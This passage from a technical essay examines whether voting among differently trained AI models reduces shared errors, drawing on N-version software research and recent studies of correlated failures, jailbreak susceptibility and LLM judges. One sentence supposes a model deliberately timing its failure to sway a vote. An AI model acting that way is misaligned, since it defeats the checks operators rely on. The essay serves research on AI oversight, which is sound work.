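Both models assume that the teams develop their programs independently. They can still allow for a common education or the same textbooks, which make certain inputs hard for everybody. Salako and Strigini (2013), in *When does ‘Diversity’ in Development Reduce Common Failures?*, extended the models to chance events during development that affect both teams. Suppose the project manager has an even chance of sending out a misleading clarification. If it is sent, each program has a 20% chance of failing on a particular input, and if it isn't, neither program fails on that input. Each program's overall chance of failing is then 10%, so if the failures were independent, both programs would fail with probability 1%. The actual probability is half of 20% × 20%, or 2%.

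Contact between development teams may still be worthwhile, because a good clarification can make each program so much more reliable that joint failures become rarer, even if the remaining failures are more closely correlated. Boeing gave a similar reason for not using diverse software on its 777 airliner, saying that the necessary isolation would have restricted communication between its engineers.

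### Several versions or one better one

The software engineer Les Hatton argued in 1997 that money is better spent on several ordinary programs with a vote than on one excellent program. He thought that, even with correlated failures, a vote among three programs would improve reliability more than spending the same money on perfecting one. He expected this advantage to grow as the required reliability rises. *N-version design Versus one Good Version* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2000) summarises his argument.

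Debugging removes the frequent faults first, so each further improvement takes more work and achieves less. The 2001 review by Littlewood and colleagues cites a study of large IBM systems in which a third of the known faults each showed up only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Testing will rarely find such a fault, but a second, separately designed program may well not have it.

Littlewood and colleagues tested whether the advantage grows with reliability by removing the worst Knight–Leveson programs step by step, to imitate a better development process. With all 27 programs, the average vote among three failed 19 times less often than the average single program. The ratio fell to 7 after the four worst were removed, then rose unevenly to 92 after 15 removals. This broadly supports Hatton. The NASA programs, which ran under six conditions, showed the opposite pattern. Voting cut the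 failure rate only about twofold in the condition where single programs were most reliable, but 64-fold in one where they failed far more often. Neither experiment was designed to study this question, but the conflicting results are enough to rule out Hatton's claim as a general law.

*N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* (2009) cites a 2001 article by Lui Sha, who asked whether a developer with limited time and money should build one reliable program or three that vote, and almost always preferred the one. A developer can sometimes get part of the benefit of separate designs by giving copies of the same program slightly different inputs. The 2001 review reports that Tandem, which made fault-tolerant computers, ran two copies of its software loosely in step and survived 82% of the failures caused by software. Many of those faults appeared only in a particular state of the machine, and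 the two machines were rarely in the same state.

Hatton's case is strongest when a developer has already made all the cheap improvements to one program and a second program of similar quality costs little. An AI operator may meet the second condition more easily than a software manager could in the 1990s, because other companies have already paid to train the alternative models, though the operator still has to test each one for the job.

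### What carries over to trained models

The Eckhardt–Lee derivation does not require human programmers. For AI, θ is the share of models from a given training recipe that fail on an input. Retraining from a new random starting point is like hiring another team that uses the same method, so the variance formula applies. Changing the data or the architecture is like changing the method, so the covariance formula applies.

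One adjustment is necessary because language models answer partly at random. Two copies of an ordinary program with the same input and internal state either both fail or both succeed, but a language model may fail on a given input only some of the time, with probability s. Two copies of one model both fail with probability s². For two separately trained models, that probability is the product of their values of s. Averaged over all the models that the training recipe could produce, separate training lowers the joint failure rate on an input by exactly the variance of s between models.

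Suppose the average model fails on some input 10% of the time. If one model in ten always fails on it and the rest never do, two copies of a randomly chosen model fail together 10% of the time, while two separately trained models fail together only 1% of the time. If instead every model fails on a random tenth of its attempts, both pairs fail together 1% of the time, so training a second model doesn't help. Separate training therefore helps with errors that are consistent within a model but differ between models.

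The sizes of the gains in the 1986 experiment can't be assumed to hold elsewhere. Popov and colleagues warn that no theory establishes which of its figures should, and that "30 times worse than independence" and "64 times better than one program" cannot both be constants of the method. If both programs were 100 times as reliable, the first figure would predict about one joint failure in a billion inputs, and the second would predict about one in ten million.

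The software results also average over random inputs, but an attacker would look for inputs that cause failures. In the running example, two programs fail together on one input in 10,000, but on one in 100 if somebody supplies only hard inputs. An attacker who can test inputs on the actual models beforehand may even find one that makes them all fail.

Isolation is also harder to arrange for AI models. The students in Virginia and California worked 3,000 miles apart and had orders not to discuss the task, while AI companies train on much of the same public text. A language model's closest equivalent to a specification is the set of examples and ratings its trainers use to define a good answer. If two companies reward the same wrong answer, their models may both learn it, however different the networks are.

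Finally, the programs in these experiments had no goals, so their failures were accidents, and the formulas describe how often accidents coincide. They don't cover how often separately trained models would pursue the same wrong outcome, or whether a model would wait to fail until a vote in which its failure would affect the result.

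## Choosing what to vary between AI systems

The records company has one model it trusts and wants other voters that won't misread the same dates. It could change almost anything about them, from the wording of their instructions to the company that built them. The table lists the main options, roughly from least to most expensive for a developer that trains its own models. *Pretraining* is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. *Fine-tuning* is the shorter training that follows and shapes how the model answers.

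| What to vary | What changes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | The random choice of words | Running the model again |
| Prompt | Instructions and worked examples | Writing and testing prompts |
| Random seed | The starting weights and the order of the training data | Another training run, or part of one |
| Fine-tuning | The examples and ratings in later training | A short training run and new examples |
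| Pretraining data | The text the model learns from | A full training run and a second collection of text |
| Architecture | The layout of the network | A full training run and new engineering |
| Developer | Usually all of the above | A second development programme, or the price of access |
| Alignment training | How developers get the model to behave as they intend | Anything from a short training run to a new way of building AI |

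The order is different for an operator who only buys models. Such an operator can add another developer's model for little more than the cost of access and testing, but cannot do a new pretraining run.

### Sampling and prompts

Running a model again corrects only its inconsistent mistakes, and an operator can lose part of that benefit by reusing the same randomness. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, tested whether a model tends to get certain questions right or wrong together. This pattern appeared when all the questions in one pass through the test shared a random seed (the number from which a computer generates its random choices) or the same worked examples in the prompt, but not when the answers were independent draws from one model. An unlucky seed or example may therefore affect a whole batch of decisions, so it seems wise to change both from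 one decision to the next.

*Model Capability Dominates* found no clear gain from varying the prompts given to copies of one model. It tested them on 50 olympiad-level mathematics problems, with a vote among eight attempts at each. When all eight attempts used the standard prompt, the model solved an average of 39.3 problems over 21 runs. Two attempts with each of four prompts solved 38. Two less varied mixes each solved 40, well within the normal variation between runs. The alternative prompts were all slightly worse than the standard one when used alone, so the mixes replaced some standard attempts with weaker ones. Switching to a smaller model from the same developer lowered the score to 31, a much larger effect than any prompt had. But the paper reports only one score for each mix, so it could easily have missed a gain of one or two problems.

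The paper's explanation is that separate attempts already have uncorrelated or even negatively correlated errors, which leaves nothing for new prompts to improve. Its calculation doesn't support this. If v of N attempts at a problem are correct, the paper estimates the correlation as

[v(v − 1) / (N(N − 1)) − v²/N²] ÷ [(v/N)(1 − v/N)],

which simplifies to −1/(N − 1) for every v between 1 and N − 1. Eight attempts give −0.14 whether one of them is right or seven are. The estimate also leaves out problems on which every attempt failed, where a new prompt might have helped most.

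### Random seeds

A developer can train a second model on the same data with the same architecture and change only the random seed. Studies from about 2021 found that such models can be almost equally accurate and still disagree on individual questions. Much of that work used BERT, an early language model that developers fine-tuned separately for each task. In BERT, a new fine-tuning seed changed the answers more than a new pretraining seed did.

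Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, found the reverse for safety failures in newer models. They pretrained three models on each of 25 datasets and gave each model the same safety training with two different seeds. They measured how often each of the 150 resulting models failed to refuse each of about 3,200 harmful requests, and how closely these failure rates matched between models.

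| What differs between the two models | Correlation of their failure rates |
|---|---|
| Only the seed for later training | 0.984 |
| The pretraining run | 0.811 |
| The pretraining run and its data | 0.779 |

Repeating the later training gave a model with almost the same weaknesses. A new pretraining run made a real difference, though the two models still failed largely on the same requests. The seed itself hardly mattered. When Chang and colleagues repeated a pretraining run with its original seed, tiny variations in the chips' arithmetic were enough to produce a different model. Its correlation with the original was about 0.84, only slightly higher than that of a model trained with a new seed.

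All 150 models were small by current standards, with about a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), because few developers can afford to repeat larger runs. Chang and colleagues cite a project that pretrained ten 7-billion-parameter models with different seeds. Each model took about 15,000 hours of A100 chip time, or nearly two years on a single chip.

To save money, a developer might train one model part of the way and then continue it as several branches, each with the remaining data in a different order. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measured what this loses. They pooled the predictions of several models and compared the result with the average single member. Pooling improves the predictions only if the members differ. Branching removed a share of that improvement equal to roughly

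0.857 × (b/T)^0.445,

where b/T is the fraction of training that the branches have in common. Sharing the first tenth of training loses about 31% of the improvement, and sharing half loses about 63%. With two models, sharing half of the training saves only a quarter of the computing, so it looks like a poor bargain. These figures come from small models that predict text one character at a time, and nobody has checked the formula at the size of a commercial model.

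Changing both the starting weights and the order of the data does not seem necessary. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) found that changing either one gives most of the benefit of pooling, and that changing the data order helps slightly more. Chang and colleagues likewise detected no increase in shared failures when two runs had only their starting weights or only their data order in common.

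If accuracy is all that matters, one larger model may be a better choice than several smaller ones pooled together. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that most of their pooled models predicted text less well than a single model with the same total number of parameters. The gap generally narrowed as the models grew, and the researchers project that pooled models will eventually do better if the trends continue.

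### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning the same pretrained model on different examples costs far less than pretraining another. The cheapest common method, LoRA, trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. In Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' experiments, pairs of LoRA models differed a quarter to half as much as pairs in which all the weights were trained further from the same starting point.

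Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested whether a model's cognitive biases come from its pretraining or its fine-tuning. They examined 32 biases, such as preferring a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% mortality rate. They fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on their own usual examples and, separately, on each other's, with three seeds each time. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same fine-tuning examples. The same was true of models that other people had fine-tuned from Llama 2 and Mistral.

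The groups were far from distinct, though. On a scale where 1 means perfectly separate groups, sorting the models by pretraining scored 0.10 and by fine-tuning examples 0.03. OLMo and T5 also differ in size, data and architecture, so the experiment shows that the choice of pretrained model matters, but not which of these differences is responsible.

Fine-tuning can still remove a known fault. If the records company finds the date problem, it can train the model on more dates. But it would want that correction in every voter, so the voters would be as similar as before. Fine-tuning looks like a weak way to keep voters from sharing faults that nobody has found yet.

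### Pretraining data

Changing the data as well as the pretraining run lowered Chang and colleagues' correlation only from 0.811 to 0.779. This is surprising, because a model's data is the obvious source of its errors. The choice of data did, however, account for about 49% of the variation in the models' overall failure rates, with an uncertainty range of 12% to 70%. Better data may therefore make every voter safer without making them fail on different requests.

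This result may not carry over to factual mistakes. A refusal depends heavily on safety training, which was the same for all 150 models, whereas a false belief about a date format could come directly from the pretraining text. If one collection of text contains the error and another doesn't, changing the data should help where changing the seed cannot. We lack a comparable experiment on factual errors. The 25 collections differed in their sources, filtering and removal of duplicates. Training models on data that differs more radically might also make them less likely to fail together.

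### Architecture and developer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared over 350 finished models. Their data included 349 models' answers to about 12,000 multiple-choice questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard, and 71 models' answers to about 14,000 from Helm, a Stanford leaderboard. When two models both got a Helm question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would have given 33%. On the Hugging Face questions, which mostly had ten options, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

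Kim and colleagues then estimated how much various similarities raised this agreement. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing an architecture added 7.6 percentage points and sharing a developer added 6.6. On Helm, sharing a developer added only 2.2 points, but two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on their errors 13.5 points more often than two average models. The corresponding figure for accuracy on Hugging Face was 5 points. An operator who picks the best model from each of two companies may therefore get less variety than expected.

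The finding about accuracy covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't show that accurate models fail together more often overall. Accurate models make fewer mistakes, and some of those may be on questions where the official answer is doubtful. The evidence on architecture is indirect, because models with the same architecture often share data or even pretrained weights. A clean test would train two architectures on the same text and compare their failures, but such evidence is scarce.

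Models from different companies can also behave almost identically. On Helm, Google's text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3, from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. Choosing models by how different their outputs are, whoever made them, may work better. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, groups of five chosen this way gave about a tenth fewer wrong majority votes than equally capable groups.

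Herambourg, Siuda and colleagues (2025), in *The ORCA Benchmark*, gave 500 everyday calculations to models from five developers. The correlation between two models' failures was about 0.40 to 0.65. By the rule of thumb for correlated votes, five such models count as only 1.4 to 1.9 independent ones. Strict marking may have raised the correlation a little, because an answer had to match a calculator's displayed result exactly and about a third of the errors involved rounding.

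### Twelve models as programmers

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) compared several of these options in one experiment, reported in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They repeated the old N-version studies with language models as the programmers. Twelve models solved 224 programming-contest problems in Python, C++, Java, C and Rust. The three kinds of prompt were a plain request, a request to reason step by step and a request for an unconventional solution. Each model wrote five programs for every combination of language and prompt, for a total of 900 programs per problem.

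As in Knight and Leveson's study, programs first had to pass an entry check, which here consisted of three basic tests. About 41% failed. Nogueira and colleagues then formed groups of three or five from the remaining programs and took a majority vote within each group. They counted a group as correct on a problem only if the majority passed every test.

Average reliability rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five. Five programs that failed independently would have reached roughly 0.95, so voting achieved 0.44 of the possible gain. The next table shows how this share depended on what the five programs had in common.

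| | Same for all five | At least two different |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Programming language | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Prompt | 0.42 | 0.44 |

Changing the model had the largest effect, while changing the prompt made little difference. The gain also depended on which models were combined. Groups drawn from OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash achieved 0.69 of the possible gain, but with one pair of weak models, voting was worse than using a single program.

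The estimate of 0.95 assumes that all tests of the same general type are equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee's result implies that even completely isolated programmers would fail together on hard tests, so similarity between the models is not the only reason for the shortfall. On extreme inputs, such as the largest values a problem allowed, 72% of pairs failed together significantly more often than chance predicts, compared with 66% on ordinary inputs. This is a drawback for anyone who wants a second model mainly for unusual cases.

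Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 faulty programs to find out why they failed. On one problem, most of the 34 faulty programs had made the same mistake, even though the 34 failed in 16 different patterns. The task was to work out which positions on a grid were connected, and these programs used totals such as the grid's dimensions and ignored the layout. On another problem, four of the twelve models wrote 209 of the 254 programs that ran out of time, and the strongest models wrote none of them.

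No combination was more reliable than GPT-OSS alone, which scored 0.98, while the best pair scored 0.97. The exact figures may not hold for other work, because contest problems have unusually clear instructions and the study left out the largest models of its time. Even so, an operator should test the best single model before paying for a group.

### What weaker voters cost

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, found a larger loss. They put 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.905, while a majority vote among all 15 scored 0.843, which amounts to about 19 more wrong answers. Models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Models of similar ability gave the most similar answers, regardless of developer. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 grouped with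 Gemini rather than with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Manrique and colleagues attribute the result to correlated errors and conclude that voting does not help, but weak voters can lower a group's accuracy even if their errors are independent. The 15 models had an average score of 0.746, and the vote of the weakest, at 0.577, counted as much as the vote of the strongest. If one model is right 95% of the time and two others are right 80% of the time, the majority is right only 94.4% of the time. If the two others are right 85% of the time, the majority is right 96.5% of the time.

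They also point out that on 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, and take this to mean that the models collectively know the answers. But if fifteen models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time.

The vote beat 11 of the 15 models, so it would have been useful to an operator who could not tell which model was best. An operator who could test the models on questions with known answers should have used Gemini or tried a vote among the top few, which the study does not report.

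*Cross-Architecture LLM Ensembles, Feature-Based Reranking and Retrieval-Augmented Prompting for Legal Information Processing* (2026) found that a mixed group did better on another set of legal questions. A vote among nine voters from several model families scored 91.9%, while the best group built from one model, Llama 3.3 70B with three prompts, scored 87.2%. Voters from different families disagreed on 17.5% of questions, compared with 11.4% for voters from the same family. However, the mixed group scored only 88.0% without its three voters based on Qwen3-235B. Most of its advantage over Llama therefore depended on that one model, and the comparison can't show how much Qwen3-235B helped because it differed from the other models and how much because it was accurate.

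Developers can also try to make models differ by rewarding disagreement during training. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues did this, their models disagreed more, but each became less accurate. The two effects largely cancelled out when the predictions were pooled.

### Different alignment training

A developer could also give each lineage different alignment training. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewards answers that human raters prefer. Other methods replace the raters with an AI that applies written principles, or train models to argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. If each method fails in different circumstances, lineages trained differently might not all become unsafe at the same time.

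Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compared seven alignment techniques against seven conditions in which a technique might not work, to see whether the techniques fail in different circumstances. The conditions include developers refusing to accept trade-offs for safety, such as a less capable product, AI abilities advancing very suddenly, and models starting to fake good behaviour early in their development. Dung and Mai tentatively conclude that many of the conditions threaten several techniques at once, though the techniques also differ noticeably. Their analysis is theoretical, and they did not measure failure rates.

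Dung and Mai discuss giving the same AI system several protections, any one of which should be enough to keep it safe. Spreading the techniques across separate lineages is weaker. If four independent techniques each fail 10% of the time and every model receives all four, the probability that they all fail is 0.01%. If each of four lineages instead receives a different one, and three votes can approve a harmful action, the probability that at least three techniques fail is 0.37%. A developer who can combine the techniques should therefore generally give all of them to every lineage, unless they interfere with one another.

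Separate lineages make more sense for techniques that are hard to combine. Dung and Mai think that learning from human feedback, learning from AI feedback and direct changes to a model's internal representations fit together fairly easily. Debate assumes that a model acquires its abilities and its alignment in the same process, but developers don't train most current models that way. Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals, would need a new architecture and new training. A voter built that way would differ from today's models in much more than its last stage of training, but it would be the most expensive option in the table.

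Applying different alignment methods to copies of one pretrained model would be much cheaper. The results on seeds and cognitive biases suggest that such copies would share many weaknesses, and the different methods might also give them different goals. But Chang and colleagues' figure of 0.984 comes from repeating one method with a new seed, so we can't use it to estimate how much the failures would differ between two methods. To find out, a developer would have to align copies of one model in several ways and compare which requests each copy handles badly.

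## Measuring whether different models fail separately

The records company now has several models that look different enough. Before it lets them delete archives, it should measure how often they are wrong about the same requests. The simplest case is a pair in which one model decides and another checks, so a mistake gets through only if both make it.

If the models' error rates are p₁ and p₂ and their error correlation is ρ, the joint error rate is

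P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

The product p₁p₂ is the rate at which both models would fail if their errors were independent. The other term is the covariance from the Littlewood–Miller model, written as the correlation times the two standard deviations. The standard deviation of an event with probability p is √(p(1 − p)).

| Main model's error rate | Checker's error rate | Correlation | Both wrong | Main model's errors caught |
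|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.36 | 4.2% | 58% |
| 10% | 10% | 0.26 | 3.3% | 67% |
| 10% | 15% | 0.26 | 4.3% | 57% |
| 10% | 5% | 0.36 | 2.9% | 71% |

A checker that is wrong 5% of the time catches the most mistakes here, even though its errors are more correlated with the main model's. A checker that is less like the main model helps, but not if it is wrong 15% of the time.

The correlation can also understate how much the models' errors overlap, because it cannot reach 1 when their error rates differ. Suppose two models err 10% and 5% of the time, and the more accurate one errs only when the other does. The correlation is only 0.69, even though the errors overlap as much as possible. The joint error rate is easier to interpret.

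### Pairs from different model families

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, used this formula to test whether pairing models from different families helps. They gave true and false claims from five datasets to 15 open-weight models, which came from five families and had between 1.7 billion and 405 billion parameters. They recorded each model's yes-or-no answer and also trained *probes*, simple classifiers meant to detect a verdict in the model's internal activity. They counted a false agreement whenever both models in a pair accepted the same false claim.

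With one kind of probe, the average error correlation was 0.36 within model families and 0.26 across them, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% of false claims to 8.9%. With a second kind of probe, the correlation was also lower across families, but false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. This was partly because two families had only one model each, and those two models were less accurate than average and could appear only in cross-family pairs. Without them, false agreement with the second probe was 8.4% both within and across families. With the first probe, it was still about one percentage point lower across families, but the difference was no longer statistically clear when the researchers compared only models of similar size.

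Correlation accounted for only about half of the false agreement, so reducing correlation by a quarter could not lower false agreement by much. Individual pairs, however, ranged from 0.5% to 29%. An operator therefore gains far more by testing particular pairs than by insisting on different model families.

Accuracy also explains why the probes did better than the models' own answers. After Gorbett and colleagues adjusted the answers so that the models answered yes as often as the probes did, false agreement was 13.3% for the answers and 9.1% for the first kind of probe. Independent errors accounted for 9.3 percentage points of the answers' rate but only 5.4 of the probes', while correlation accounted for nearly the same amount in both, 4.0 and 3.7 points. The comparison favours the probes because they had learned from labelled examples. The models also answered without reasoning first, so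 these rates may not apply to models that reason.

### Agreement, accuracy and biased marking

How often two models agree is a poor measure of whether they share mistakes. Two models that are each right 90% of the time and err independently will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. If each is right only half the time, the figure is 50%. Agreement rises with accuracy even when the errors are independent.

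Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure they call CAPA:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

The expected agreement is how often independent models of the same accuracy would agree, so a CAPA of 0 means the models agree no more than their accuracy predicts. On four-option questions, two models with 90% accuracy would agree 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 / 3 = 81.3% of the time if they were independent. If they agree 88% of the time, their CAPA is 0.36. CAPA counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. This suits a vote with many options, because different wrong answers do not add up to a majority. CAPA can also use the probability a model gives each option. A yes-or-no vote has only one wrong answer, so the ordinary error correlation is usually enough.

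Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with others in its band from different developers. Mistakes were more similar among the more accurate models, which is consistent with what Kim and colleagues found on other leaderboards. Question difficulty explained little of the trend, and Goel and colleagues could not establish its cause. Still, the trend suggests that an operator should repeat any old measurement of shared mistakes before replacing its voters with newer, more capable models.

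They also had nine models judge free-text answers from 39 models without seeing the official solutions. All nine judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama had scored 51% on a multiple-choice version of the questions and the smaller Qwen only 41%. An auditor who relies on such a judge will therefore tend to miss the shared mistakes that the audit is supposed to find.

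### Nine judges worth about two votes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven developers on tasks such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority view of 100 people served as the correct answer. On the main set of 1,000 questions, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. By the rule of thumb for correlated votes, nine such models are equivalent to 2.18 independent ones.

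All nine models were wrong on 51 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. They gave the same answer on 319 questions, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%. On the other two sets of this kind, the best model beat the vote by 2.5 and 6.5 points.

Kohli also kept only the best model from each family. These seven models counted as 1.93 votes, fewer than the original nine models did. The three most correlated pairs were all between models from different families, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60. Telling the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46. Giving more weight to accurate models, or using other established ways to combine votes, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what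 independent voters would have achieved.

Some of these errors may be reasonable minority readings, since people often disagreed about the right answers. But that cannot be the whole explanation, because the nine models still counted as only 2.67 votes on the 179 questions where at least 80% of people agreed.

Kohli advises caution whenever the effective number of votes is less than half the actual number. According to the formula, N voters fail this check when the average correlation between their errors exceeds 1/(N − 1). The limit is 0.125 for nine voters but 0.5 for three, so a small panel can pass even when its errors are strongly correlated. The effective number seems more useful for deciding whether to add another voter than for approving a panel of three or four.

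### Three or more models

Pairwise figures also don't show how often three or more models all fail together. Suppose each of three models is wrong on 10 of 100 questions, and each pair is wrong together on four. All three could be failing on the same four questions, or each pair could share a different four, with no question that all three get wrong.

| Questions out of 100 | Same four questions | Different questions for each pair |
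|---|---|---|
| Each model wrong | 10 | 10 |
| Each pair wrong together | 4 | 4 |
| All three wrong | 4 | 0 |
| Majority wrong | 4 | 12 |

The error rates and pairwise correlations are the same in both columns, but the vote makes fewer than half as many mistakes as a single model in one column and more mistakes than a single model in the other. The operator therefore has to count wrong majorities directly.

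Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that, for three or more models, pairwise correlations cannot determine how often all of them fail together. That rate limits any system that picks one of the models' answers, whether by voting or by sending each question to the most suitable model, because there is no right answer to pick when every model is wrong.

Chen measured how often all models fail on the same problem, using 67 models from 21 providers. No model solved 17 (5.2%) of the 330 mathematics problems that all of them had attempted. The best single model scored 83.6%, so even a perfect method of choosing among the answers could have added only 11.2 percentage points. An operator can calculate this limit from one marked test before building anything.

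Chen then tried to predict the 5.2% from the pairwise figures. The standard method gives each model a hidden score that follows a bell curve, with correlations between the scores. A simple version with one average correlation predicted that all the models would fail on 2.1% of the problems. Using each pair's own correlation raised the prediction to 2.3%. There were only 17 such failures, so the 95% confidence interval for the observed rate is wide, from 3.0% to 8.1%, but even its lower end is above both predictions.

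One explanation is that all models fail on certain problems. These problems set a minimum failure rate however many models the group has, as the 2% shared fault did for identical copies. The bell-curve method instead assumes that the rate keeps falling towards zero as the group grows. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) used a similar method to estimate the lowest error rate a group can reach. If Chen is right, such estimates can be too low.

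The gap was absent for two models and grew with group size. For a panel of four, a prediction from pairwise figures may therefore be fairly accurate, though counting is safer. The 17 problems are also worth reading, since a wrong official answer or a marking error can make every model appear to fail. Chen had to re-mark all the outputs after finding that an earlier marking program had misread wordy answers and changed one model's score by 26 points.

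The form of a question can affect how often models fail together more than its subject does. Chen found that none of 130 multiple-choice science questions were answered wrongly by all 52 models with complete results. When models answered 79 of the questions without seeing the options, they all failed on 10, or 12.7%. Multiple choice hides shared ignorance because, as with the questions on Colombian law, at least one model in a large group is almost sure to guess right. A yes-or-no vote has the same problem, so the records company should also ask each model for the expiry date and the document it relied on.

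### Copies as the standard of comparison

A diverse group is worth using only if it outperforms the copies that the operator could run instead. Chen compared votes among three different models with votes among three answers from the best single model, using only models of similar accuracy. The error correlation was 0.42 between different models and 0.80 between answers from the same model. The diverse groups scored 2.7 percentage points higher on average, ranging from 1.0 to 5.0 points depending on how Chen divided the samples. On the mathematics problems, the gain was 2 points and might have been due to chance.

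Matching the models' accuracy was essential. When Chen tried all 455 groups of three from a pool of 15 models without matching them for accuracy, the vote on a hard set of questions scored an average of 10 points below the group's best member.

Copies can fail together so often that doing better than them is a low standard. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026), three copies of one model each judged the same teammate in a cooperative task. For the Claude models in the study, all three copies were wrong together 4.7 to 18.6 times as often as independence predicts. Most of the excess came from some teammates being harder to judge than others. When the copies had no hint, most of them picked the option listed first. Different models may share this habit, so an auditor should shuffle the options.

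### Clues without an answer key

Once the models are in use, nobody knows the right answers in advance. Gorbett and colleagues suggest asking each model about both a claim and its opposite. For the archive, these could be "a contract protects this file today" and "no contract protects this file today". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. If two models each accept both claims, they share an error, and the auditor can tell this without knowing which claim is false. The rate at which both models contradict themselves is therefore a lower bound on the rate of shared errors.

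In the paper's illustration, two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in six of those they also both accept the true one. The real rate of shared error is 10%, but counting contradictions detects only 6%. In the other four pairs, both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, which looks the same as judging both claims correctly. The date fault would probably go undetected in this way, because a model that thinks the contract has expired will consistently say that the file is unprotected.

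This blind spot was often large. After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, contradictions revealed 30% to 78% of the shared errors in the models' answers, depending on the dataset. For the probes, the range was 5% to 77%. The method finds few shared errors in models that seldom contradict themselves, so a low result is not reassuring, though a high one is a good reason to reject a pair. The auditor must also check that the claims really are opposites, because if both are true, a model is right to accept both.

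In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Ross Tieman and Evan Markou compared how models write. They collected repeated responses from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and compressed the texts in pairs. Compression software saves space by reusing patterns, so two texts with a similar structure take up less space when compressed together. Some of this saving comes only from the length of the texts and the characters they contain. The researchers estimated that part by shuffling the bytes in each text, then removed it. They used the remaining saving to calculate a diversity score for each pair of models.

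Pairs with higher scores shared fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks. After the researchers controlled for accuracy and differences in meaning, the average correlation was −0.216, with a 95% interval from −0.309 to −0.122. It was negative on all ten benchmarks but weakened to −0.106 when they used one of the other measures of meaning. The −0.216 correlation accounts for about 5% of the variation between pairs, so an operator can use the score to help draw up a shortlist, but not to establish that two particular models fail separately.

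Groups of five chosen by this score produced 11.4 wrong majorities per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for other equally capable groups. Correct majorities rose from 71.6 to 72.4. When Tieman and Markou required four of the five models to agree, the chosen groups answered fewer questions and were no more accurate on those they answered. The benefit may therefore disappear under a strict quorum.

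### Which cases to test, and how many

Auditors can test models to find faults or to estimate how often the models will fail in use. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, explains that these aims call for different test cases. Hard and suspicious cases are best for finding faults, while estimating the failure rate requires cases in the proportions that real users will produce.

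The choice of test cases also changes the correlation. Suppose two models each fail on half of the requests with an awkward date format and on 1% of all others, and their failures are independent within each type. If awkward dates make up 1% of real requests, both models fail on 0.26% of requests and their error correlation is 0.16. If an auditor tests the same two models on a set where half the requests have awkward dates, both fail on 12.5% of cases and the correlation is 0.32. Zhao notes that an auditor can still include extra hard cases by weighting the results by how often each kind of case occurs in practice.

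Measuring average correlations takes fairly few cases, and Kohli's effective number of votes stabilized after about 200 questions. Ruling out rare joint failures takes many more. If 300 independent cases produce no joint failure, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. Supporting a claim that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 cases without a joint failure. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) reports that a model with no observed failures in an evaluation of size one million could still fail about five times in a million. The cases also need to be unrelated, because 300 requests about one contract are much weaker evidence than 300 about different contracts.

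### An audit in order

For the archive, the company could proceed as follows.

1. Write down the voting rule, what counts as a failure and how many failures are acceptable. A wrong deletion is permanent, so the company should count wrong approvals separately from wrong refusals.
2. Collect past requests in their usual proportions, and a separate set of rare and difficult ones.
3. Establish the right answers with people or ordinary software, without help from the candidate models or close relatives of them.
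4. Run every candidate several times on every case, with the same documents and tools it will have in service. Record its reasons as well as its vote.
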